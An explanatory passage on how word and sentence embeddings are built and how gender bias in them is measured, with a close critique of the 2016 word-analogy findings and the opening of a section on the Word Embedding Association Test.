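# Social bias, negation and number in word and sentence embeddings

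## How text becomes vectors, and what counts as bias or error in them

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word, a sentence or a longer passage. Engineers build embeddings so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together, which lets a computer compare texts by comparing numbers. Search engines rely on them, and so do chatbots that look up documents before they answer. But closeness does not always mean what users want it to mean. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed that embeddings carry gender stereotypes, with "nurse" lying nearer to words for women than to words for men. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) found that the vectors for a sentence and its negation stay closer together than their meanings would suggest.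 Judging either finding requires knowing what closeness between vectors measures, which depends on how engineers build the vectors.

### Counting neighbours

Embeddings are based on an idea from 1950s linguistics. Zellig Harris, J. R. Firth and Martin Joos noticed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts, as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" both appear near "eye" and "examined". Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis. *Distributional Semantics* (Boleda, 2026) treats it as a causal claim, that similar meaning produces similar use, and describes practical methods as inferring in the opposite direction, from use to meaning. This inference is often correct. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a reader who has never met the word "ongchoi" but reads that it is sautéed with garlic, is served over rice and has leaves. The reader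 has seen spinach and chard in similar contexts and correctly guesses that ongchoi is a leafy green. But words can also share contexts for reasons other than shared meaning, and inferring meaning from use cannot distinguish these cases.

A computer can do the reader's work by counting. Take every occurrence of a word in a large body of text, look at the four words on either side, and record how often each other word appears there. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia:

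| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1683 | 1670 |
| information | 5 | 3982 | 3325 |

Each row is already a crude embedding, with "cherry" represented by the vector [442, 8, 2]. A full table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 columns, and most of its cells are zero.

The usual score of closeness between two such rows is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

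$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. For "cherry" and "information" this is 442 × 5 + 8 × 3982 + 2 × 3325 = 40,716. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The lengths are about 442 and 5,188, so the cosine is 40,716 / 2,293,000, or 0.018, and the two rows are almost at right angles. The same calculation for "digital" and "information" gives 0.996, an angle of about five degrees. Frequent words have large counts throughout their rows, so without dividing by the lengths they would look similar to every other word. Counts are never negative, so cosines between rows of counts run from 0 to 1, but vectors with negative entries can have cosines as low as −1.

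### word2vec and GloVe

Rows of raw counts are long and mostly zeros. Most embeddings in use are instead short vectors, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers, and no single number has a clear interpretation. Jurafsky and Martin trace them to latent semantic analysis, a method from around 1990 that compressed a table of words and documents into 300 dimensions. In the 2000s researchers also obtained short vectors by training neural networks to predict words. The best-known tool for making such vectors is word2vec, a software package from Google. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) sets out skip-gram with negative sampling, the training method that most people mean by "word2vec".

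The program begins by giving every word random vectors, one for its role as a target and one for its role as a neighbour. It then works through the text. When it reaches "tablespoon of apricot jam", it takes "apricot" as the target $w$ and "jam" as a true neighbour $c_+$, and draws a few words at random from the vocabulary, say "matrix" and "Tolstoy", as false neighbours $c_1,\dots,c_k$. The model's estimate that a word $c$ is a true neighbour of $w$ is $\sigma(c\cdot w)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each step then shifts the target vector:

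$$w \leftarrow w+\eta\Big[\big(1-\sigma(c_+\cdot w)\big)\,c_+-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma(c_i\cdot w)\,c_i\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. The vector for "apricot" moves towards the vector for "jam" and away from those for "matrix" and "Tolstoy". It moves a lot when the estimate is badly wrong and hardly at all once it is right. The program adjusts the neighbour vectors in the same way. After billions of such steps, it keeps the target vectors as the embedding and discards the prediction task.

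This procedure can place two words close together even if they never appear side by side, because they share neighbours. Jurafsky and Martin call this second-order co-occurrence ("wrote" and "said") and distinguish it from first-order co-occurrence, where the words themselves appear together ("wrote" and "book"). The two can give different results, as they do for "nurse". Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", since writers tend to leave common assumptions unsaid. Counting word pairs directly would therefore associate "nurse" with "male". Its word2vec vector is nevertheless closer to "female", because the other words around "nurse" resemble those around words for women.

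Some training choices affect what closeness means. With a context window of two words on either side, the nearest words to "Hogwarts" are other fictional schools, but with five, they are "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy". Before training, word2vec also discards many occurrences of very common words, including "not", because seeing a word like "the" near "France" gives little information about France. The formula that Mikolov and colleagues chose discards about nine in ten occurrences of a word that makes up one thousandth of the text.

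GloVe, the other widely used method, starts from the finished table of counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, explain it with "ice" and "steam". In a text collection of six billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. For "water", which has to do with both, the ratio is 1.36, and for "fashion", which has to do with neither, 0.96. So the ratios pick out what distinguishes the two words and cancel the rest. To build this into the vectors, GloVe fits them so that, for every pair of words $i$ and $k$ that occur together,

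$$w_i\cdot\tilde w_k+b_i+\tilde b_k\approx\log X_{ik}$$

where $X_{ik}$ is the count in the table, $\tilde w_k$ is the neighbour vector of $k$, and the two $b$ terms are constants that absorb how common each word is. Rare pairs get less weight in the fit, since their counts are noisy. Now subtract the equation for "steam" from the equation for "ice". Constants aside, $(w_{ice}-w_{steam})\cdot\tilde w_k$ comes out as the logarithm of the ratio: about 2.2 for "solid", −2.5 for "gas" and close to zero for "fashion". The difference between two word vectors has thereby acquired a meaning of its own, roughly "solid as against gaseous". The well-known sum king − man + woman ≈ queen works with such differences, as do the gender analogies of 2016.

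Word2vec and GloVe are more similar than their descriptions suggest. Pennington and colleagues show that grouping identical word pairs turns word2vec's skip-gram objective into a sum over the same table of co-occurrence counts that GloVe uses, and Jurafsky and Martin credit Levy and Goldberg with a related result from 2014. Both methods produce static word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context. These vectors are based only on which words appear near each other, so whether a writer asserted something, denied it or was joking affects them only through the neighbouring words.

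### From words to sentences

If each word has only one vector, "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the device. From 2018 onwards, models such as ELMo and BERT removed this limit by computing a word's vector from the sentence around it, so "mouse" gets a different vector in a sentence about the animal than in one about the device. BERT is a transformer, a neural network that recomputes the vector of each token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, using the vectors of the other tokens.

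Search needs one vector for the whole sentence or passage. The simplest way to get one is pooling, usually by averaging the word vectors. This works surprisingly well. Mikolov and colleagues found that the sum of the vectors for "Russian" and "river" lies close to the vector for "Volga River". They attribute this to the training objective, which makes the vectors behave like logarithms of probabilities. Adding two vectors therefore multiplies the probabilities, and the words that score high in the result are those that fit both.

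Averaging static word vectors loses word order, though, so "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector. Each word also contributes only a small share of the average. Suppose a sentence has nine words whose vectors are orthogonal and equal in length. If we add "not" as a tenth vector, of the same length and orthogonal to the rest, the cosine between the old average and the new one is $\sqrt{9/10}$, about 0.95. Adding "very" would give the same figure. Real word vectors are not orthogonal, and in a model like BERT, "not" also changes the vectors of the other words, so averaging doesn't necessarily hide a negation there, but it doesn't emphasize one either.

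Most present-day text embedding models therefore go through a further stage, contrastive training. The trainer supplies pairs of texts that ought to lie close together, along with texts that ought not to. For a text $q$, a partner $d^+$ and an unrelated or wrong text $d^-$, a common form of the quantity to minimise is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)}}{e^{s(q,d^+)}+e^{s(q,d^-)}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity score, a cosine or dot product. The value falls as $q$ and $d^+$ draw together and as $q$ and $d^-$ move apart. This is the word2vec idea again, applied to whole texts, with the difference that people now choose what counts as a pair.

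The choice of training pairs decides much of what the model learns. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list the usual sources as sentences that human raters have scored for similarity, sentence pairs labelled by whether the first implies or contradicts the second, and search queries with passages that answer them. Some methods need no labels. SimCSE, for example, runs the same sentence through the network twice with random parts switched off and treats the two results as a pair. Sun and colleagues argue that nearly all of this material rewards overlap of wording and topic and teaches little about a speaker's intent or stance. Contradiction labels are a partial exception, since a contradictory sentence can serve as the text to push away. The newest embedding models start from large language models, but these too generally need contrastive training before their vectors are useful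 for comparison. Smaller models of the BERT type remain common because they need less computation to run.

### Search and the supply of documents to language models

Older search methods match words, so they fail when the searcher and the writer chose different ones. Embeddings avoid this problem. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a bi-encoder, which cuts documents into passages of perhaps a hundred tokens and stores a vector for each. It then computes a vector for each query and returns the passages whose vectors score highest against it. Systems increasingly pass the results of this retrieval to a language model. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system that gets the question "What year was the premiere of *The Magic Flute*?" fetches the best-scoring passages, puts them before the question and has the language model answer from them. Companies use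 this method to let a model work from private records or from news that appeared after its training.

A model that processes the query and the passage together is more accurate, but it would have to process the entire collection again for every query, so in practice systems use it only to re-order a short list. The bi-encoder computes each passage's vector before the query is known, so the comparison cannot use any distinction that the vector omits. A language model that then processes the passage's text may well detect that the ladder is "not safe", but only if the passage is on the short list.

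### Association, stereotype, harm and semantic error

The word "bias" has several meanings in this literature. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of them about embeddings, and found that many never explain what behaviour is harmful, to whom, or why. Distinguishing between what the vectors contain, what people believe, and what a system does to people removes much of the confusion.

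An association is the closeness of two items in the embedding, regardless of what anyone says about them. "Coffee" and "cup" are associated, though the things themselves are not similar. "Nurse" and "woman" are associated too, but Bolukbasi and colleagues do not count that alone as bias, because "nurse" is also fairly close to "man", since all three words refer to humans. Unequal distances suggest bias when the word has no gender by definition, as with "nurse", but are harmless for words that do, such as "brother" or "businesswoman". A bias score is any number that expresses how strongly a model links a social group with an attribute, such as the cosine of "nurse" with "woman" minus its cosine with "man". It directly measures an association.

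A stereotype is a belief that people hold. Bolukbasi and colleagues define stereotypes as biases that are widely held among a group of people, while Blodgett and colleagues use the term more narrowly for negative generalisations about social groups. If most of the nurses in a newspaper's pages are women because most nurses in the region are, accurate reporting will associate nurses with women even if nobody is prejudiced. Calling that association a stereotype requires evidence about beliefs, which has to come from asking people. On the narrower definition, one must also say what is negative about it. Bolukbasi and colleagues partly answer this when they discuss benevolent sexism, noting that even a flattering association can work against women if it weakens their link with other words, such as "professional".

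Blodgett and colleagues distinguish between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes jobs, credit or other opportunities unfairly between groups. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for a computer science student that finds two web pages identical except for the names John and Mary, and the embedding causes John's page to rank higher. Representational harm occurs when a system shows a group in a worse light, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. A writing tool that referred to every nurse as "she" would misrepresent the profession even if nobody lost a job as a result. Researchers have tended to cite allocational harm but measure something else. Of the 146 papers they surveyed, 30 gave it as a motive, and only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite later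 effects that they had not measured, such as unfair filtering of résumés. Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harm as bad in its own right, so that researchers would not need to cite such effects to justify studying it.

A semantic error concerns truth conditions, the situations in which a sentence would be true. "The ladder is safe" and "the ladder is not safe" cannot both be true, so a system that treats them as alike makes a semantic error. So does a system that treats a dose of 5 milligrams like one of 50. A high cosine between the ladder sentences is not in itself an error, because both are about the ladder's safety, and someone who searches for "is this ladder safe?" needs to find the second one if the ladder is unsafe. The error occurs when a system treats closeness as agreement, for instance by deleting one of two conflicting inspection reports as a duplicate,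 or by citing one as support for the other.

Once the task is fixed, a tester can use logic to decide in advance whether "safe" and "not safe" may count as the same. But there is no right answer for how close "nurse" should be to "woman" until someone chooses a standard. The standard could be that "nurse" is equally distant from "woman" and "man", or that the distances match the share of women among nurses, and an embedding that meets one standard may fail the other.

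## Gender as a direction: the word analogies of 2016

Bolukbasi and colleagues held that a word with no gender by definition should lie as close to "he" as to "she". To measure departures from this standard, they represented gender as the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". Their paper became famous for analogies like the one in its title, but later work showed that these analogies are weak evidence of bias, partly because of how the software works and partly because of the geometry. The paper also measured occupation words directly against the gender vector, and those results have held up better.

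### How vector arithmetic solves an analogy

Suppose someone asks which word relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big". Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, answer such questions by computing biggest − big + small and finding the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. If the vectors are good, that word is "smallest". In general, the answer to "$a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to what?" is

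$$x^*=\underset{x\notin\{a,\,a^*,\,b\}}{\arg\max}\ \cos(x,\ b+a^*-a)$$

where arg max picks the word $x$ that gives the largest value. The condition underneath bars the three words of the question from being the answer. Mikolov and colleagues mention this only in a parenthesis, but it became central to the dispute over bias. They also wrote 19,544 questions of this kind, in 14 categories such as capitals, currencies, plurals and family words, and other researchers adopted the set as a standard test of embeddings.

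Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that the arithmetic is less mysterious than it looks. If all vectors have length one, the cosine above equals $x\cdot b+x\cdot a^*-x\cdot a$ divided by the length of $b+a^*-a$. That length is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect which one wins, and the program is really maximising

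$$\cos(x,b)+\cos(x,a^*)-\cos(x,a)$$

The method completes "man is to woman as king is to what?" by finding a word that is similar to "king" and "woman" but not to "man". It adds and subtracts these similarities without checking whether the relation between the first two words also holds between the other two, and one large similarity can outweigh the rest. It completes "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" with "Mosul" rather than "Iraq". "Iraq" is slightly more similar to "England" (0.153 against 0.130), but "Mosul" is much more similar to "Baghdad" (0.755 against 0.631).

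The obvious remedy is to compare the relations themselves, by choosing the $x$ for which $x-b$ points in the same direction as $a^*-a$, but this reduced accuracy from 62.7% to 14.5% when Levy and Goldberg tried it on the standard test. Many words differ from "king" in a feminine direction without being royal, and a rule based only on direction cannot distinguish them from "queen".

Researchers are still studying why differences between word vectors represent relations. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple model. It describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, and assumes that each attribute independently affects which other words appear nearby. The co-occurrence of two words, relative to chance, is then a product with one factor per attribute, so its logarithm is a sum with one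 term per attribute. Vectors fitted to that logarithm, as GloVe's are, have the same additive structure. Switching "masculine" to "feminine" therefore shifts every vector by the same amount, and king − man + woman equals queen exactly. The pattern persists even if one deletes from the corpus all pairings of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart, because it comes from each word's relations with the rest of the vocabulary.

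### Pairs parallel to "she" and "he"

An ordinary analogy question supplies three words, and whoever chooses them can steer the result. Bolukbasi and colleagues supplied only two, "she" and "he", and had a program search the vocabulary for pairs $x$ and $y$ such that "she is to $x$ as he is to $y$". With $a$ for "she" and $b$ for "he", the score of a pair is

$$S_{(a,b)}(x,y)=\begin{cases}\cos(a-b,\;x-y) & \text{if } \lVert x-y\rVert\le\delta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

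The cosine is high when the step from $y$ to $x$ points in nearly the same direction as the step from "he" to "she". The threshold $\delta$ keeps the two words close together, which avoids the problem that Levy and Goldberg had found with direction alone. Without the threshold, the best feminine partner for almost any word is "her", because "her" is so feminine. Bolukbasi and colleagues set $\delta=1$. For vectors of length one, $\lVert x-y\rVert^2=2-2\cos(x,y)$, so a distance of at most 1 means a cosine of at least 0.5, or an angle of at most 60 degrees.

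They ran the search on a word2vec embedding that Google had trained on news articles, with 300 numbers per word. They started from the 50,000 most frequent entries and kept the 26,377 that were short and entirely lower-case. Ten crowd workers in the United States then judged each of the 150 best-scoring pairs, saying whether it made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. By the paper's count, at least five workers found 72 of the pairs gender-appropriate, and at least five found 29 of them stereotyped. The votes for some of the pairs were:

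| "She" word | "He" word | Votes for "appropriate" | Votes for "stereotype" |
|---|---|---|---|
| midwife | doctor | 1 | 10 |
| sewing | carpentry | 2 | 9 |
| nurse | surgeon | 1 | 9 |
| softball | baseball | 4 | 8 |
| hairdresser | barber | 6 | 5 |
| handbag | briefcase | 8 | 3 |
| queen | king | 10 | 0 |

The figure of 29 counts the pairs with six or more votes for "stereotype". In the full list of votes, 38 pairs have five or more. The workers' instructions gave "doctor : man :: nurse : woman" as an example of a stereotype, which may have raised the votes for "nurse" and "surgeon" but probably doesn't explain the votes for "sewing" and "carpentry".

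The 150 pairs are also the most parallel that the program could find among hundreds of millions. They show that some of the strongest gender contrasts in the embedding match stereotypes, but not how strongly a typical word is associated with either gender. Measuring that requires a set of words chosen in advance.

### Occupations on the line between "he" and "she"

Bolukbasi and colleagues projected each occupation's vector onto the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". The result is a number that is positive if the word is closer to "she" and negative if it is closer to "he". They preferred this pair to "woman" and "man" because pronouns are frequent and have fewer other senses, whereas "man" can also mean humanity. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" came out at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the "he" end.

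Ten crowd workers rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The Spearman correlation between their ratings and the projections was 0.51, where 1 would mean that both rank the occupations identically. So the embedding's ordering of occupations resembles the public's, with many exceptions. Bolukbasi and colleagues also projected the occupations in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages. Its ordering correlated 0.81 with that of the news embedding, so the pattern is not limited to word2vec or news text. The two embeddings agree with each other more than the news embedding agrees with people, which suggests that some of what they share is not stereotype. It could be accurate reporting of who holds which job, or other senses of the words.

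### From ten pairs to one direction

A single pair of words is an unreliable guide to gender because the words can have other uses. "Man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and "grandfather", unlike "grandmother", can be a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: three of pronouns (she–he, her–his and herself–himself), two of family words (mother–father and daughter–son), one of names (Mary–John) and four of general terms (woman–man, girl–boy, gal–guy and female–male).

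To check that these pairs capture what people mean by gender, they asked crowd workers for words that are male or female by definition, such as "menswear", and words that are male or female by stereotype, such as "football". They kept the 50 most frequent suggestions for each gender in each category. They then used each pair to sort the words. With she–he, for example, they called a word female if it lay closer to "she" than to "he". This pair sorted 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped words correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. The lowest scores were 75%, for Mary–John on the definitional words and for female–male on the stereotyped ones.

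The ten differences point in related but distinct directions. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, found an average cosine of 0.5 between them, against 0.00 for differences between random words. To extract what the pairs share, Bolukbasi and colleagues took the principal component of the ten differences $d_1,\dots,d_{10}$. This is the vector of length one that best lines up with all of them together:

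$$g=\underset{\lVert u\rVert=1}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{i=1}^{10}(u\cdot d_i)^2$$

Because of the squaring, it doesn't matter whether a difference runs from male to female or the other way. This one direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, whereas the variation among ten random vectors is spread much more evenly across directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues called $g$ the gender direction.

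They used it to define two bias scores. Direct bias is the average overlap between the gender direction and a set $N$ of words that ought to be neutral:

$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}\lvert\cos(w,g)\rvert^{c}$$

The exponent $c$ sets how strict the score is. With $c=0$, any overlap counts as 1, which might suit college admissions, where even a slight preference is unacceptable. With $c=1$, the score is the average size of the overlap. It came to 0.08 for 327 occupations, and Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But a random direction in 300 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with any fixed direction, so the occupations overlap with gender less than twice as much as random vectors would. Because the score averages absolute values, it also doesn't show which words are responsible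 or which gender they lean toward.

Someone must also decide which words belong in $N$. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 gender-specific words by hand from a list based on dictionary definitions and treated the rest as neutral unless a classifier trained on those 218 words marked them as gender-specific. They acknowledge that the choice is subjective. "Beard" is on their list, for example, although some women have beards.

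Indirect bias concerns two neutral words that lie close together because both lean the same way. "Receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", although receptionists have no particular connection with either sport. To measure how much of a similarity comes from gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues split each vector into a part along $g$ and the rest, $w_\perp=w-(w\cdot g)\,g$. They then compared the similarity of the full vectors with the similarity of what remains:

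$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{1}{w\cdot v}\left(w\cdot v-\frac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert\,\lVert v_\perp\rVert}\right)$$

Suppose two words have a cosine of 0.30 and each has a component of 0.30 along $g$. Projecting out gender lowers their dot product to 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21. Each remainder has length $\sqrt{0.91}$, so the new cosine is 0.21/0.91, or 0.23, and $\beta=(0.30-0.23)/0.30$, or about 23%. For "softball", $\beta$ was 67% with "receptionist" and 35% with "waitress", but −1% with "pitcher", a softball term. For "football", it was 31% with "businessman" and 2% with "footballer".

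These figures are plausible, but $\beta$ is a share of the original similarity, so a tiny gender component can produce a large percentage when two words are barely similar. Bolukbasi and colleagues also note that nobody can check the percentages, because there is no independent record of how much of a similarity gender causes. They then used the same split to remove gender from the vectors of neutral words.

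### "Woman is to doctor": the answer the code excludes

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that the best-known analogy, about the computer programmer and the homemaker, came from the standard three-word method, not the search for parallel pairs. The search could not have produced this analogy because it covered only the 50,000 most frequent entries in the embedding, and "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th.

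This matters because of the rule that bars the question's own words. If someone asks "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the natural unbiased answer is "doctor". The code cannot return it. Whatever the vectors look like, the program must name some other word, and many of the words near "doctor" will sound like a stereotype when paired with "woman". Nissim and colleagues removed the rule and asked again:

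| Question | Answer with the rule | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

They also ran the standard test without the rule, and accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.21. Usually the program repeated a word from the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". The well-known successes of vector arithmetic therefore depend on the same rule as the controversial analogies. The rule does no harm for most of the test questions, since a capital and its country usually have different names, and it misleads only when the right answer may be a word already in the question.

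An embedding that answers "doctor" without the rule may still be biased, because the method then returns the question word nearly every time. In Levy and Goldberg's sum, a candidate's score is its cosine with "doctor", plus its cosine with "woman", minus its cosine with "man". "Doctor" has a cosine of 1 with itself, so a rival whose cosine with "doctor" is 0.5 would need to lean towards "woman" by 0.5 more than "doctor" does. Zhang and colleagues measured this lean for 48,088 words with each of the ten gender pairs, and its standard deviation was only 0.053. The method returns the question word even for "king", whose female counterpart is clearly "queen". It always finds a difference with the rule and almost never finds one without it, so neither version is a good test for bias.

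The search for parallel pairs has a milder form of the same limitation. If $x$ and $y$ are the same word, their difference is zero and the pair gets no score, so "she is to doctor as he is to doctor" can never appear on the list. The settings also affect the outcome. Nissim and colleagues used the search formula to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" and got "midwife" with the original settings. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.9 changed the answer to "nurse", and lowering it to 0.8 gave "doctors". Keeping $\delta$ at 1 but enlarging the vocabulary to 100,000 words gave "gynecologist", which had narrowly missed the original cut-off. There is no list of correct answers to use for tuning these settings.

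People also choose which questions to ask and which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues that reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". The researchers had accidentally entered the question the wrong way round, so they had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They had looked down the list of top answers until they saw one that fitted the expected prejudice. They corrected the mistake in later versions, but in five of the six examples in the second version, a word from the question would have ranked above the reported answer if the code had allowed question words as answers.

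### Why the answer stays near "computer programmer"

Three years before this dispute, Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, had found the underlying weakness in tests unrelated to bias. He tested word2vec embeddings on questions such as "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?". When he allowed the question's words as answers, the program returned the starting word ("scream" in this example) 93% of the time. Adding the difference between the vectors for "debug" and "debugging" was not enough to get from "scream" to "screaming".

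Linzen then tested how much of the method's success depended on that difference. He discarded the first two words and had the program name the nearest neighbour of the third. This solved 70% of the questions on plurals. Subtracting the difference instead of adding it, which moves in the wrong direction, still solved 45%. A plural is usually so close to its singular that the program finds it whether it adds or subtracts the difference. Plurals were an extreme case, though. Over the whole test, the full method solved 60% of the questions and the nearest-neighbour version only 24%, so the difference did contribute.

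Zhang and colleagues applied this reasoning to the title analogy. To answer "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?", the program computes

$$\text{computer programmer}+(\text{woman}-\text{man})$$

and looks for the nearest permitted word. If "woman" and "man" had the same vector, the bracket would be zero and the result would be "computer programmer" itself. Zhang and colleagues show by a limit argument that as the vector for "woman" approaches the vector for "man", the result approaches "computer programmer". In the Google News embedding, the two vectors are indeed close. Their cosine is 0.77, against an average of 0.13 for random pairs of words, and each is the other's nearest neighbour. The result should therefore lie near "computer programmer", and since the code forbids that answer, the program has to pick another word from the area. "Homemaker" is one, with a cosine of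 0.50 to "computer programmer". Zhang and colleagues conclude that word similarity explains the analogy and gender bias does not.

They back this up with questions where gender is irrelevant. The program completes "man is to apple as woman is to what?" with "apples", which is not the female form of "apple". The program has found a close neighbour of "apple", and the reader infers the relation. Zhang and colleagues repeated this with 550 word pairs from the standard test that have no connection with gender, such as countries and their capitals. Given "man", "woman" and the first word of a pair, the program returned the second word in 22% of cases, and in 76% for plurals.

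The argument shows that a striking answer is not enough to establish bias, but it does not rule out that gender played a part in this one. The cosine of 0.77 between "man" and "woman" is high for two words, but vectors of length one with that cosine are still 0.68 apart. Adding a step of that length at right angles to "computer programmer" gives a point whose cosine with "computer programmer" is about 0.83. This is close enough to explain why the program returns "computer programmer" when allowed to. But other words are also near that point, so closeness to "computer programmer" does not by itself explain why the program picks "homemaker".

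Levy and Goldberg's sum separates the two influences. A candidate's score is

$$\underbrace{\cos(x,\text{computer programmer})}_{\text{similarity}}+\underbrace{\cos(x,\text{woman})-\cos(x,\text{man})}_{\text{gender bias score}}$$

The similarity term largely decides which words are candidates, because it varies much more from word to word, and the bias score can then decide between words that are about equally similar. For "apple", the plural is so similar that the bias score hardly matters. For "computer programmer", Linzen's nearest-neighbour check would show whether "homemaker" is still the best answer when the bias score is left out. Zhang and colleagues report the cosine of 0.50 but not how the other neighbours rank, so the analogy is compatible with both the presence and the absence of bias. They suggest that the similarity between "computer programmer" and "homemaker" is itself noise,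 since neither is common and they have no obvious linguistic relation. But both name occupations, which is reason enough for them to appear in similar contexts.

Zhang and colleagues go too far when they extend the criticism to the search for parallel pairs, arguing that it too just returns similar words. They describe the threshold as a distance of exactly 1, but the formula allows any distance up to 1, and the program ranks pairs within that limit by direction. If the search chose pairs only by similarity, the list should be full of pairs like "apple" and "apples". Instead, it contains no singular with its own plural, and about half the pairs are like "queen" and "king". So the search does find gender contrasts, although $\delta$ and vocabulary size affect which ones.

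### What does not depend on analogies

In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) used a measure other than the unreliable analogy test to examine whether differences between word vectors represent relations. They tested whether the differences between correctly matched words, such as "France" and "Paris" or "China" and "Beijing", were more parallel than those between mismatched words, such as "France" and "Beijing". On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The Google News embedding scored 0.85 for inflections such as plurals, but only 0.56 for encyclopedic relations such as capitals and 0.54 for relations such as synonyms and antonyms. Much of the apparent parallelism in the last two groups arises because whole classes of words occupy separate regions, so any capital differs from any country in a similar way.

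That is a much less serious weakness in a gender direction, which only has to separate words for women from words for men, than in a method for finding the right capital for each country. Projecting an occupation onto she − he involves no search for a matching word, no barred words and no threshold, so the criticisms by Linzen and by Nissim and colleagues do not apply to it. They do not undermine the correlations of 0.51 with human ratings and 0.81 between embeddings, or the sorting of stereotyped words. The sorting is perhaps the best evidence in the paper, because the workers supplied those words without seeing anything from the embedding. It is a test on easy cases, though, since it used only the most frequent suggestions.

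The critics do not deny that embeddings are biased. Nissim and colleagues write that embeddings contain human biases that need attention, but that analogies are probably the wrong tool for finding them. Zhang and colleagues likewise say they are not arguing that embeddings are free of bias.

The result of a projection also depends on which pair of words defines gender. Zhang and colleagues projected 320 occupations onto each of the ten differences separately. All ten gave the same direction, male or female, for only about a quarter of the occupations. "Surgeon" leaned male on she–he but female on woman–man. They also tried 58 words for traits that a psychological inventory from 1974 classes as socially desirable in men or in women, such as "assertive" and "compassionate". On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement with the inventory was 0.35 for she–he and 0.07 for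 woman–man. They found similar instability when they changed an occupation from singular to plural.

Bolukbasi and colleagues combined the ten pairs into one direction for their bias formulas, which should reduce this noise, but they used only she–he when they measured the correlation with human ratings. An average over hundreds of occupations can also be reliable even if many of the individual scores are not. The evidence therefore supports the claim that occupations in these embeddings tend to follow gender stereotypes. It gives much less support to a claim about any single word, such as "surgeon", unless several gender pairs give a similar result.

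Researchers have since applied the method to models that compute a word's vector from its context, often using several gender directions together. In these models, the projection can reflect grammar as well as stereotype. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) examined BERT's vectors for professions in sentences that identify a person's gender with words such as the Dutch "vrouw" (woman). When the name of the profession had a feminine ending, its vector fell on the female side regardless of the pronoun in the sentence or the stereotype about the job.

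## The Word Embedding Association Test

A bias score for a single word is unreliable. "Surgeon", for example, leaned male with one pair of gender words and female with another. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) compared whole sets of words instead. The sets came from psychology experiments that had measured associations in people, so each embedding result could be compared with a human one. This method, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), became the most common association test for embeddings. Social scientists also use it to study the people who wrote the text an embedding was trained on.

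### From reaction times to cosines

The Implicit Association Test (IAT), introduced by Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz in 1998, measures how easily a person pairs two concepts. Participants sort words that appear one at a time on a screen by pressing one of two keys as fast as possible. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects share the other key with unpleasant words. In another round, insects share a key with pleasant words, and flowers with unpleasant words. People are much faster when flowers and pleasant words share a key. Psychologists infer that people associate the two, but disagree about whether such an association amounts to a belief. The test can also use first names common among white and Black Americans in place of flowers and insects.

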